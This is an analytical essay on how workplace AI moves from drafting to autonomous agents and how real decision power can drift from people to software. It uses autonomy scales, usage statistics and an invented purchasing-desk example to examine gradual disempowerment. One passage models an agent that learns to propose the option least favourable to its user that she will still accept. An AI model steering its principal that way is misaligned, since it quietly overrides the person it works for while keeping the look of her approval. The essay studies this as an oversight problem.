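# How AI moves from writing assistant to autonomous agent at work, and how decision power accumulates

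## Kinds of workplace AI and the steps between them

Workplace artificial intelligence (AI) is software that writes, summarises, ranks, recommends or acts for people in their jobs. Firms often adopt it gradually. Employees first ask it for drafts. Later it summarises documents, ranks options and prepares work for someone to sign, and in some offices it now carries out the work without anyone checking each action. Each step is a delegation, in which someone hands over a task or a choice within a task, and most are too small to be formally discussed. Some researchers suspect that many small delegations could together deprive people of much of their influence over society without any sudden takeover, a hypothesis they call gradual disempowerment. Judging this hypothesis requires knowing what people hand over at each step, which depends on the kind of software.

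### From language model to agent

Most of this software runs on a language model, a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which fragment is likely to come next and adding it. To build the model, developers run enormous amounts of text through a network of simple calculating units and adjust the strengths of the connections between them when the output is wrong, rather than writing rules by hand. A second round of training rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, so that the program answers requests instead of just continuing a sentence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, separates the model from the system that developers build around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. The same model can be used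 in a tool that only drafts letters and in one that sends them.

A writing assistant takes an instruction, sometimes with notes, and returns a draft. A summariser takes documents and returns a shorter text, which leaves things out. A recommender takes a set of options and a criterion, and returns a ranking or a single suggestion. At work, these tools mostly run on request. A copilot runs inside the program where someone is already working, such as a code editor. It reads what is open there and may suggest the next line unasked, but the line has no effect until the person accepts it. All of these are assistive tools, because a person still takes the action.

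A user gives an AI agent a goal. The software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, connects it to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a company database. The model writes a next step, for instance a search for suppliers of a certain bearing. The scaffolding runs the search and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then writes another step, and the loop continues until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it. The user never listed those steps and may not see them. The main practical difference from a copilot is that an agent can send a message or change a record that nobody specifically asked for, because doing so seemed to serve the goal.

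### From text completion to agents, 2020 to 2026

The American company OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020 and opened it to outside developers the following month. A user typed the beginning of a text and the model continued it. GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, applied the same method to programming and previewed its Copilot in 2021. ChatGPT followed in late 2022, and its chat window let office workers who had never written code use a language model to draft and summarise text.

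Agents arrived as products in 2024 and 2025. Cognition released Devin, which writes software, and OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser. Better scaffolding helped, and so did better models, especially those trained to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents on the market at the end of 2025. Developers had released 24 of these, or given them major new agent features, within the previous two years. Thirteen of the 30 were platforms for automating business processes, 12 were chat applications with tools attached, and five worked mainly through a browser or device screen.

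ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity both launched in 2022 and gained agent features later, so a firm that bought a chat assistant in 2023 may now have an agent without having chosen to buy one. By 2026 companies were also using agents for purchasing. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Pactum AI, whose agents negotiate with a large number of Walmart's suppliers.

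### Two scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting company-built agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. Around the middle, it suggests one option and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. Higher still, it acts first and reports afterwards. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person.

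A single number of this kind describes deciding and acting fairly well but covers little of the work that comes before them. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. They also warned that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it.

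The split shows how one tool can rank high on one function and low on another. For example, an ordinary stock-keeping program might follow a rule to order 500 more seals when fewer than 200 remain. The rule is almost fully automatic in acting but does almost no analysis. A language model that reads and ranks every supplier's bid but cannot send an email has the opposite profile. Which of the two is "more autonomous" depends on the function being compared.

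*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead names five levels of autonomy after the role left to the user. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to run without the user's involvement. In the paper's example, a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. The model, tools and request stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

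At level 1, the user is an *operator*, who plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. A *collaborator*, at level 2, edits a shared plan, keeps some of the tasks, and can take over the agent's work at any moment. A *consultant*, at level 3, may not be able to take over. The agent plans and works for long stretches, asking for the user's preferences along the way, and the user can pause it or send it comments. At level 4, the agent contacts an *approver* only when it lacks a password, meets an obstacle it can't get past, or needs consent to a consequential action. An *observer*, at level 5, has an activity log and an emergency off-switch.

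Since the model doesn't change between these levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. A simulation by Trumpler and colleagues modestly supports this view. It used the beer distribution game, a classic exercise in which firms along a supply chain order stock from one another. They scored each agent's autonomy and found only a weak link with costs. More autonomy helped the firms nearer the source of supply and hurt those nearer the customer. One simulated game cannot settle the matter, but the result fits poorly with the idea that autonomy simply increases as agents get better.

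The word "consultant" refers to the person in Feng and colleagues' five user roles, but in an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues it refers to the AI, which a person calls on when needed. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, presents the two scales side by side.

Staufer and colleagues applied the user-role scale to real products and found that many spanned more than one level. Chat assistants mostly fell between levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at 4 or 5. For business platforms, the level depended on whether the agent was being set up or already running. During setup, an employee chooses what triggers the agent and what it may access, which makes the employee an operator or a collaborator. Once the agent is running, a new email or a changed database entry can trigger it without anyone's involvement, and it often works at levels 3 to 5. One such product, HubSpot's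 Breeze, requires a person's approval by default, but its automatically triggered agents can run without it. The researchers relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved, so the assigned levels describe what the products allow better than what customers do with them.

*Defining AI Agents* also repeats a claim from 2025 that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This seems to contradict the many level 5 ratings, but the claim and the ratings probably define autonomy differently. Level 5 requires only that the agent finish the job without the user's input. A person may still have chosen the job and can still switch the agent off.

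### The purchasing desk

Later sections return to this invented example. A firm that makes water pumps employs one buyer, who orders motors, seals and cartons from about sixty suppliers. When stock runs low, she asks several of them for bids, reads the replies, picks one, writes up the order and sends it. Over a few years, the firm brings AI into her work in five steps.

First, a writing assistant drafts her emails. She tells it what she needs and whom to ask, corrects the draft and sends it. She loses little by no longer writing the requests herself, though she tended to notice that a specification was out of date while writing it out.

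Next, the firm has the AI summarize bids. It condenses eight twelve-page bids into one page, and the buyer no longer reads the bids themselves. If the summary leaves out one supplier's charge for unreturned pallets, she won't know about it until the invoice arrives.

Then the software ranks the suppliers by price, delivery time and past defects, so she no longer compares them herself. She can still choose the supplier in third place. The ranking depends on how many days' delay a one per cent discount is worth, and unless she sets that figure, the software uses one from the vendor or the model.

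At the fourth step, an agent prepares orders for the buyer to sign. It monitors stock, requests bids, selects the top-ranked supplier, and fills in the quantity and date. The buyer no longer starts the purchase or picks the supplier, but she can still approve or refuse the order. Approval here means a person's consent to a single AI action or proposal before it takes effect, whether or not that consent amounts to a decision.

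Finally, the firm lets the agent place any order under €5,000 by itself. Software makers call this setting auto-approve, because the agent acts without asking a person about each step. She no longer sees small orders before they bind the firm, though larger ones still come to her.

The table places the desk on both scales. The first four columns of entries use Parasuraman and colleagues' scale, and the last describes her role in Feng and colleagues' terms.

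| Step | Gathering | Analysing | Choosing | Acting | Buyer's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts emails | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer, with AI wording | Operator |
| Summarises bids | AI extracts the terms | Mostly AI | Buyer | Buyer | Operator |
| Ranks suppliers | AI | AI | AI suggests, buyer picks | Buyer | Operator |
| Prepares orders | AI | AI | AI proposes, buyer approves | AI, once she signs | Approver, arguably operator |
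| Places orders under €5,000 | AI | AI | AI | AI | Observer below the limit, approver above it |

The last column stays the same for the first three steps. The user is the operator in all three because she starts each task and sends every message, but by the third step the software does nearly all the reading and comparing. A firm that tracked only the user's role would record no change until the fourth step. Tracking the four functions would reveal the earlier shift, although drafting fits them awkwardly because it is not quite analysis or action.

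The fourth step is hard to place for another reason. The agent plans the whole purchase and the buyer only consents, which sounds like level 4. But the agent can do nothing binding without her consent, and Feng and colleagues class an agent that must consult its user before each action as low in autonomy. Trumpler and colleagues object that scales with a few fixed levels leave too much to the judgement of whoever applies them, which seems fair here. They would score autonomy on a continuous scale, task by task, and keep measuring it after the agent is deployed.

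They also separate autonomy from authority, which is permission to make particular decisions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) divide that permission further by action. They distinguish the right to propose something in a research team from the rights to carry it out, approve it or stop it, and say that teams can delegate routine, reversible actions more freely than costly ones. In an office, the agent may have the right to order €4,000 worth of seals but not to add a new supplier to the list or raise its own limit.

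At all five steps, the firm sets the goal, which is to get parts on time at a tolerable price. According to Trumpler and colleagues, an agent at low levels of autonomy takes over execution. As autonomy rises, it also takes over forming tasks, then breaking down the goal, and, at levels 4 and 5, interpreting the goal. When a cheap supplier is often late, for example, somebody has to decide what "tolerable" means. At the first step, the buyer decides this for each purchase. At the last step, the agent decides it for orders under €5,000, within any rules the buyer or her manager wrote beforehand.

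## How much work has been handed to AI by late 2026

The pump maker is invented, so only data can show how far real firms have gone along its five steps. The data would need to measure the extent of delegation, meaning how much of their work, and how many of the choices within it, people have handed to AI. Nobody can observe this directly, so researchers count the people who use an AI product, or measure what share of AI-written text comes from agents, how long the delegated tasks would take a person, or how much people let the AI decide for itself.

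These measures differ, sometimes by a lot. In June 2026, about one in six of OpenAI's business users had recently used its agent Codex, but Codex produced nearly two thirds of the text that it and ChatGPT together wrote for business users.

### Codex in three populations

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 for writing software, and people now also use it to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate messages. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares the use of Codex and ChatGPT among personal account holders, business account holders and OpenAI's own workers. OpenAI staff wrote the paper with two academics it paid as contractors. The company benefits if customers believe work is moving to agents, and outsiders can't easily check the figures because they come from OpenAI's private logs.

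The paper's main unit is the output token, a fragment of text that the model writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. The table's first two rows cover the four weeks to 11 June 2026, and the last two cover only the final week. A skill is a reusable set of instructions or tools, such as a team's rules for drawing charts.

| | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
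| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Nearly all |
| Codex share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first two rows differ so much because a few people use Codex very heavily. Suppose nine lawyers each generate 1,000 tokens in chat while a tenth generates 9,000 with an agent. The agent then generates half the department's tokens, though only a tenth of the lawyers use it. Something like this happens in the business accounts, where Codex generated 88.3% of all engineers' tokens but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. Among legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%.

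Agents also write more text for each job. A chat assistant answers a question once, while an agent may write a plan, several commands and a failed first attempt before the version the user sees. So a 63.3% share of tokens does not mean agents did 63.3% of AI-assisted work, let alone all work. Johnston and colleagues say most users outside OpenAI still do the majority of their work directly.

In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about 20% of their tokens, and within another month about 75%. But OpenAI makes Codex, was running training sessions at the time, and put no limit on how much AI its workers could use. Few employers would do that, so the figures are better evidence of what a determined employer can achieve in a few months than of what will happen elsewhere.

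OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that Codex accounted for 64% of output tokens across business customers in June. This is nearly the same number from the same company, so it hardly counts as a second confirmation. The more useful finding is that the gap between firms has widened. Each month, OpenAI ranks its business customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top tenth with the middle tenth. The top tenth generated 2.6 times as many tokens per user as the middle tenth in January and 8.3 times as many in June. Some gap is built in, because OpenAI picks the top firms by the same measure it then compares, but this doesn't explain why the gap tripled.

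The number of weekly Codex users in customers' legal departments has also grown 108-fold since February, compared with fivefold among engineers. The multiple is so large mostly because the starting number was tiny, as is clear from the 1.9% for the average legal user. Agents are spreading beyond software, but coding and running software systems still account for nearly three quarters of the messages that business customers send to OpenAI's agents.

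### Longer tasks

Johnston and colleagues also used an automated classifier to estimate how long the tasks people gave Codex would take an experienced person without AI. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated to take at least an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests estimated to take at least eight hours, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

These figures cover only a small sample of personal-account users who let OpenAI train on their data. A single long request is enough for a user to count, so the share would rise if people sent more requests of the same kind as before.

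A rough calculation suggests that people sent longer requests as well as more of them. If requests above a given length arrive at random, at an average of *m* per user per month, the share of users who send at least one is 1 − e^(−*m*). The rise from 35.4% to 70.2% then means that *m* grew about 2.8-fold for requests of an hour or more, and the rise from 2.1% to 25.6% means that it grew about 14-fold for requests of eight hours or more. If people had only sent more requests, with the same mix of lengths, *m* would have grown by the same factor in both cases. Users differ enormously in how many requests they send, so the exact factors are unreliable, but requests probably did get longer.

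The classifier judged what people asked Codex to do, not whether Codex did it. Anthropic (2026), which makes the competing Claude models, found in data from November 2025 that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a human longer. Models have improved since, but the eight-hour figure is still only an upper limit on the work people successfully handed over. It is also weak evidence of how closely they stayed involved afterwards. In Codex, the first request in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work, so people seem to hand over a large piece first and then correct it with smaller requests.

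### The automation share of Claude conversations

Anthropic has tracked how people work with Claude since early 2025 in its Anthropic Economic Index reports. A classifier sorts each conversation into one of five patterns, two of which count as automation. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a *feedback loop*, the user mainly reports what went wrong. In the other three patterns, which count as augmentation, the user learns something, improves a piece of work with Claude, or asks Claude to check work already done.

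In January 2025, augmentation led automation by 56% to 41% on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. By August, the share of directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39%, and Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. They suggested that models had become better at getting things right the first time, or that people had learned to trust them with whole tasks.

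Three months later, augmentation was ahead again at 52%, while automation had fallen to 45% and directive conversations to 32%. Anthropic thought that new features, such as file creation and memory across conversations, might have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still saw an underlying trend towards automation, because automation's share was higher in November than in January.

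A footnote by Appel and colleagues gives reason for caution about both turns. They had switched to a newer Claude model as the classifier, and it counted 49% of the August conversations as automated. The older model counted 45% of the same conversations, which would probably have kept augmentation ahead. The change of classifier alone moved the result by four points, as much as the fall that Anthropic reported for November. Directive use still rose when measured with the older model, so some shift did occur in 2025, but the finding that automation "overtook" augmentation may be due as much to the new classifier as to changes in how people used Claude.

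Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation on Claude.ai had risen slightly again by February 2026, and that users were leaving Claude slightly more autonomy than in November. Both can rise together because a person may go back and forth with Claude many times while leaving it most of the choices. A person may also leave Claude no choices in a single instruction, such as a request to translate a paragraph.

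Many programmers also moved from the chat site to Claude Code, an agent that works directly on their files. Anthropic counts much of this work under its API, the connection through which other software calls the model. When people move their most hands-off work out of chat, the chat that remains looks more collaborative, even if they are delegating more overall. In August 2025, 77% of API use was automated. That share fell sharply by February 2026, perhaps because Claude Code had brought programmers who supervise their agents to the API, which firms had mostly used for unattended jobs. Someone who looked at only chat or only the API could easily mistake such a move for a change in people's willingness to delegate.

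In the February data, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks, and more likely to work through them with Claude. They also got successful results more often, even on the same kinds of task. Anthropic points out that people who found Claude useless will have left, so the comparison can't show how experience changes any one person. Still, if familiarity alone pushed people towards full delegation, the longer-term users should have handed over whole tasks more often than newer users.

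### Latitude in chat and in Claude Code

For the June 2026 edition, Anthropic measured latitude more directly by scoring each conversation from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy) according to how much Claude decided for itself. Translations and calculations scored low because the request largely determines the answer. Websites, games and presentations scored high because many versions would be acceptable and the user usually hasn't specified which one, so Claude has to choose.

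Anthropic then compared Claude Code with ordinary chat and Cowork (its agent for office tasks) combined. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and by 0.37 points on average. About a third of this gap arose because people use them to make different things. The rest arose because people handed more of the same task to Claude Code.

People asked for similar blog posts and articles in Claude Code as in chat and Cowork. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced one took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Over 13 rounds, a writer can reject the opening, move a paragraph and notice a factual error. With one prompt, Claude settles all of this before the writer sees anything. The writer may still rewrite the result in another program, where Anthropic would not see it.

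The product seems to explain more of the gap between Claude Code and the chat and Cowork conversations than the model does. Claude Code did use stronger models, with 54% of its sessions running on Opus, the most capable family in the comparison, against 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. But when Anthropic looked only at conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet, a gap of 0.26 points remained, about 70% of the original. A plausible reason is that Claude Code can open files, run a command and try again if it fails, whereas a chat assistant stops after each reply, which gives the user a chance to decide something.

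Some of the remaining gap must come from the users, because people who want to hand over a whole job tend to open the tool made for it. The difference of 0.37 points on a five-point scale is also modest, much smaller than the difference between 13 rounds and one. Still, the comparison is consistent with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. So are OpenAI's data, in which the heaviest business customers generate more than eight times as much text per user as typical ones, although both have access to the same models.

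A firm can therefore delegate more without any advance in AI. If the pump maker replaced its chat assistant with an agent built on the same model, the buyer might start letting the agent make choices she used to make as she worked.

### Agent hours at Anthropic

As of mid-November 2026, Anthropic had last updated the index on 26 June, but in October it published a study of its own workforce. The study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), compared the hours employees worked with the hours their interactive agents ran. Agent hours overtook human hours in March (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*), and by August they were six times as high.

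An OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile of Codex use ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, while the median employee ran 2.5 hours. Because one person can run several agents at once, a ratio of six to one does not mean that agents did six sevenths of the work at Anthropic. According to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, staff in an earlier Anthropic study could fully delegate no more than 20% of their tasks, mostly the tedious ones. Better models arrived between the two studies, but an agent can run for hours on work that still needs a person at several points.

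The October study suggests that it often does. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions that employees spent managing agents, rather than doing the work itself, rose from 10% to 22%. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hochstein (2026) objects in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The objection seems right, because a firm could double its agent hours by having agents write reports that nobody needs.

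### Firms in surveys and official statistics

OpenAI and Anthropic are better suited to this kind of work than any other workplace. For ordinary firms, the first question is whether they use AI at all, and the answer depends heavily on how the question is asked.

The highest figure comes from a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June 2026, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that 36% of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion, so the result is weak evidence about small firms. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI.

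A third method is to measure what firms buy. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from the payments company Ramp and, as Benaich explains, cover the businesses in Ramp's transaction sample, 55.9% of which made such a payment. These firms may not be representative of American businesses as a whole. Payment data also exclude employees' use of free chatbots.

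The US Census Bureau's figures are much lower and probably the best guide to the typical firm. The bureau sends its survey to about 200,000 businesses of all sizes every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that the share of businesses that had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% around the end of September 2026. Large firms use AI much more. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the six most recent surveys and found a share of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees, compared with 21% to 24% among those with fewer than 50.

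Longer comparisons need care because in November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any business function. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that the measured rate jumped from about 10% to about 18% with the new wording. A chart joining the two series would falsely show a sudden boom. On 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question, which may disturb the series again.

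A firm that uses AI may use it very little. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. By contrast, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment, Tabarrok writes. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents were already running a large part of ordinary business by early 2026. It does not show that little was handed over, though, because delegation can grow for some time without reducing the number of jobs.

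More recent interviews found larger changes, though among keener users. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. Because these firms are Anthropic's customers, the interviews can show how delegation proceeds at companies already doing it, but not how common it is.

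These adoption rates don't distinguish firms whose AI is only allowed to look things up from firms whose AI is allowed to act. For the pump maker, this difference matters more than whether it has bought an AI product. If its agent can read the supplier list but can't send orders, the buyer still has to make every purchase.

Usage logs only partly show how much work has been handed to AI. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of turns in Codex (a request and the work that follows) involved at least one outside tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. But both a web search and a change to a customer's record count as tool use. OpenAI's figures on plugins are somewhat more informative, because these add-ons can connect an agent to a company's data and let it take actions in the company's systems. In a given week, 21% of active users at the heaviest-using firms used a plugin, compared with 9%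 at typical firms. The 9% is a rough indicator, since firms can connect agents in other ways and some plugins only fetch documents, but it suggests that most employees with access to these tools were not yet using them to act inside company systems. OpenAI adds that the leading firms set rules for when an agent may act and how people review its riskier decisions.

### Tokens, hours and decisions

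Even perfect data on tokens and hours would leave out much of what the gradual disempowerment hypothesis is about, because neither measures decisions. At the purchasing desk, eight emails asking suppliers for bids might come to 2,000 tokens. A ranking that puts one supplier first might take only 50, but it has far more influence on who gets the order.

The desk's last step, which lets orders under €5,000 go out unsigned, would barely show up in such data. The agent prepares each order as it did when the buyer still signed, writing about the same number of tokens and running for about as long. Neither the length of the task nor the firm's number of users increases, yet the buyer no longer decides on small purchases. Conversely, if she asked for three drafts of every email instead of one, the token count would triple without her handing over any more decisions.

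Logs also don't show what happens after the AI answers. If it recommends a supplier, Anthropic or OpenAI may be able to see the recommendation, but not whether the buyer followed it, rejected it, or had already made up her mind. Token counts don't measure the stakes either, since an order for €40 of cartons can take as much text as one for €4,000 of seals.

Anthropic's 1-to-5 score comes closest to counting choices because it rates how much the AI decided by itself. But it treats choosing a website's colour the same as choosing a supplier, and it covers only what happened in the conversation. To learn how many purchasing decisions had passed to the agent, the pump maker would have to record which supplier the agent put first, which one the buyer chose, whether she had looked at any others, and what the order was worth.

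## Formal authority, real authority and decision power

Such a record would help separate two things that people easily confuse: who has the right to choose the supplier, and whose choice wins.

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. The pump maker's buyer has it through the first four steps because nobody else is allowed to sign an order. Real authority is effective control over which option is chosen, whoever signs. At the fourth step, she might still sign every order while the agent in effect picks every supplier. Decision power is real authority added up over many decisions, each weighted by its stakes, so control over a thousand carton orders may amount to less than control over one factory lease.

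Responsibility means having to answer for the result, and it usually follows formal authority. If cheap motors start to fail, the managing director will question the buyer, whatever the software recommended. Influence is broader and weaker than real authority. A brochure, a colleague's remark or last month's late delivery may sway the buyer's choice of supplier without deciding it. One can tell whether an AI has real authority or only influence by what happens when it proposes something the buyer would not have chosen herself.

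In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter with an AI-made shortlist, a credit officer with a risk score and a procurement director with a ranked list of suppliers. Each gives the final approval, but the system has already determined what they look at first and what they never see. Bader calls this the autonomy paradox, and points out that a signature identifies who was accountable but not who shaped the decision. The article has no data on how often approval is a formality. Long before language models, however, economists explained that this can happen when the approver knows too little or has too few options.

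### When the superior knows less

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, ask when a superior who can always overrule a subordinate will actually do so. If the subordinate knows much more than she does and their interests don't conflict too badly, she will let his decision stand, because her own choice would probably be worse. He then has real authority without formal authority.

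In their model, the two must choose one project or none. The projects all look alike at first and at least one would do serious damage, so neither person wants to pick blindly. Each puts effort into finding out what the projects are worth. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she succeeds, she takes the best project for the firm, worth *B*. If only he succeeds, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to the firm on average. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how well his interests match hers. She accepts, because *αB* is better than nothing. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

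*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·α·B*.

To apply this to the purchasing desk, suppose that the best supplier is worth 100 to the firm and the software's favourite is worth 80 on average. The buyer has enough information to judge 20% of orders herself, and the software has enough to choose on 90%. She then decides 20% of orders, the software's choice goes through on 72%, and the other 8% stall. The expected gain is 77.6. If she gave up her right to overrule the software and could only advise it when it found nothing, the gain would be 74. Her right to overrule adds only 3.6 because it matters only on the 18% of orders where she and the software both know enough to choose. If a heavier workload cuts the share of orders she can judge from 20% to 5%, that right adds only 0.9, even though her formal authority hasn't changed.

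In the model, the buyer's benefit from becoming better informed is proportional to 1 − *αe*, which is 0.28 at the desk. If better software raises *e* to 0.99 and *α* to 0.95, it falls to about 0.06. A sensible buyer will therefore check less as the software improves, and will lose real authority even if every decision to skip a check was reasonable. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency also reduce the real authority of the person formally in charge.

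In the model, a human subordinate searches harder for good projects when he expects his proposals to go through, so a superior who interferes less gets more initiative from him. This part of the model fits software badly, because a ranking program does not search less when the buyer might overrule it. If she checks its rankings less, the firm saves her time but gains no extra initiative, so the case for an inattentive superior is weaker with software than with staff.

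A veto can be useful even to someone who knows little. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a case where one of the plausible projects would lose money and the subordinate can prove facts about the projects. The superior can then refuse every proposal until the subordinate shows that it isn't the losing one. The buyer could likewise refuse any order for motors that comes without the supplier's current safety certificate. This rule is easy to apply and would prevent a known kind of disaster, but the agent would still choose among the suppliers with certificates.

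The model also covers a case close to the desk's fifth step, in which a superior lets work begin without approval but can stop it later at a cost. She will step in only when letting the work continue would lose more than stopping it would cost. If cancelling an order costs €300 and the buyer later finds a supplier who is €200 cheaper, she will leave the order alone. So the agent has real authority wherever undoing a mistake would cost more than it saves.

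### When the proposer controls the options

A fully informed approver can still lose control if she can only accept or reject a proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies this problem in local budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a level of spending, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback set by law, perhaps last year's budget or nothing. The official wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want, so he can propose the most spending that a majority finds no worse than the fallback, even if the typical voter would prefer less.

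The same logic applies when the proposer wants less instead of more. Suppose the pump maker's agent proposes how many days' supply of seals to keep in stock, and the finance department has set it up to favour 10 days. The buyer wants 50 days, but if she refuses the proposal, the existing rule of 80 days stays in force. She dislikes too much stock as much as too little, so she will accept anything between 20 and 80 days, since nothing in that range is further from 50 than the existing rule is. The agent proposes 20, the closest figure to 10 that she will accept, and she agrees. Nobody has deceived her, but she is no better off than if she had refused, while finance has moved the figure from 80 to 20.

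The worse the fallback is for the buyer, the more the proposer can get. If refusal meant 60 days, the agent could get no lower than 40, but if it meant 90, the buyer would accept 10, which is what finance wants. Urgency also makes refusal worse for the buyer. When the factory has two days of seals left, refusing an order may stop production, so she will approve one from a supplier she dislikes.

A firm can therefore strengthen an approver by reducing the harm a refusal would cause, for instance by keeping a small reserve of seals. This may give her more power than sending her extra things to approve. Romer and Rosenthal reach a similar conclusion about taxes, though they admit it looks perverse. A large majority of voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because they can then reject the proposal without losing the service altogether.

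If the buyer can amend the proposal, she changes 20 days to 50 and the agent loses its advantage, whatever the fallback. Asking for alternatives may help little, because the same agent could offer her 20, 19 and 18. She would do better with a second proposer, such as a tool that the production manager has set to favour 90 days. Each tool would then have to propose a figure closer to 50 than the other's to win her approval.

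Bader also wants employees to have alternatives, enough evidence to assess a recommendation, and a workable way to challenge it. The stock example suggests that the alternatives should come from a different source. The right to amend helps the buyer in that example because she knows she wants 50 days. If she stopped studying stock levels a year ago, it won't help her much, and she is in the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior.

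The example probably overstates what today's purchasing software would do. A simple program would propose 10 because 10 scores best, the buyer would refuse, and the stock would stay at 80. To propose 20, the software would need some knowledge of what she will accept. It could acquire this without any plan to bargain, if the vendor kept adjusting it to win more approvals. The evidence from committees is also qualified, since *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that control of the agenda alone can determine a group's decision in some circumstances, but does not settle the limits of those circumstances.

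### A test of real authority

Approval rates are a poor guide to who is in control, because people mostly approve proposals they agree with anyway. The test of real authority is how often the AI's proposal prevails when the person would have chosen differently on their own.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent prepares 1,000 orders. If the buyer had studied the original bids on her own, she would have picked the same supplier for 900 orders and a different one for 100. She overturns 15 of those 100 and signs everything else. Her approval rate is 98.5%, and the agent's choice stands in 85% of the cases where she would have chosen differently.

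No one could have learned this from the approval rate alone. She would still have approved 98.5% of the orders if she and the agent had disagreed on only 15 and she had overturned the agent every time.

The 85% also needs interpretation, because the buyer may give way for good reasons. Suppose the agent's supplier was better in 80 of the 100 disagreements and the buyer's was better in 20. The table compares two buyers who each overturn 15 orders.

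| | Overturned when the agent was right (80 orders) | Overturned when the buyer was right (20 orders) |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive buyer | 0 | 15 |
| Inattentive buyer | 12 | 3 |

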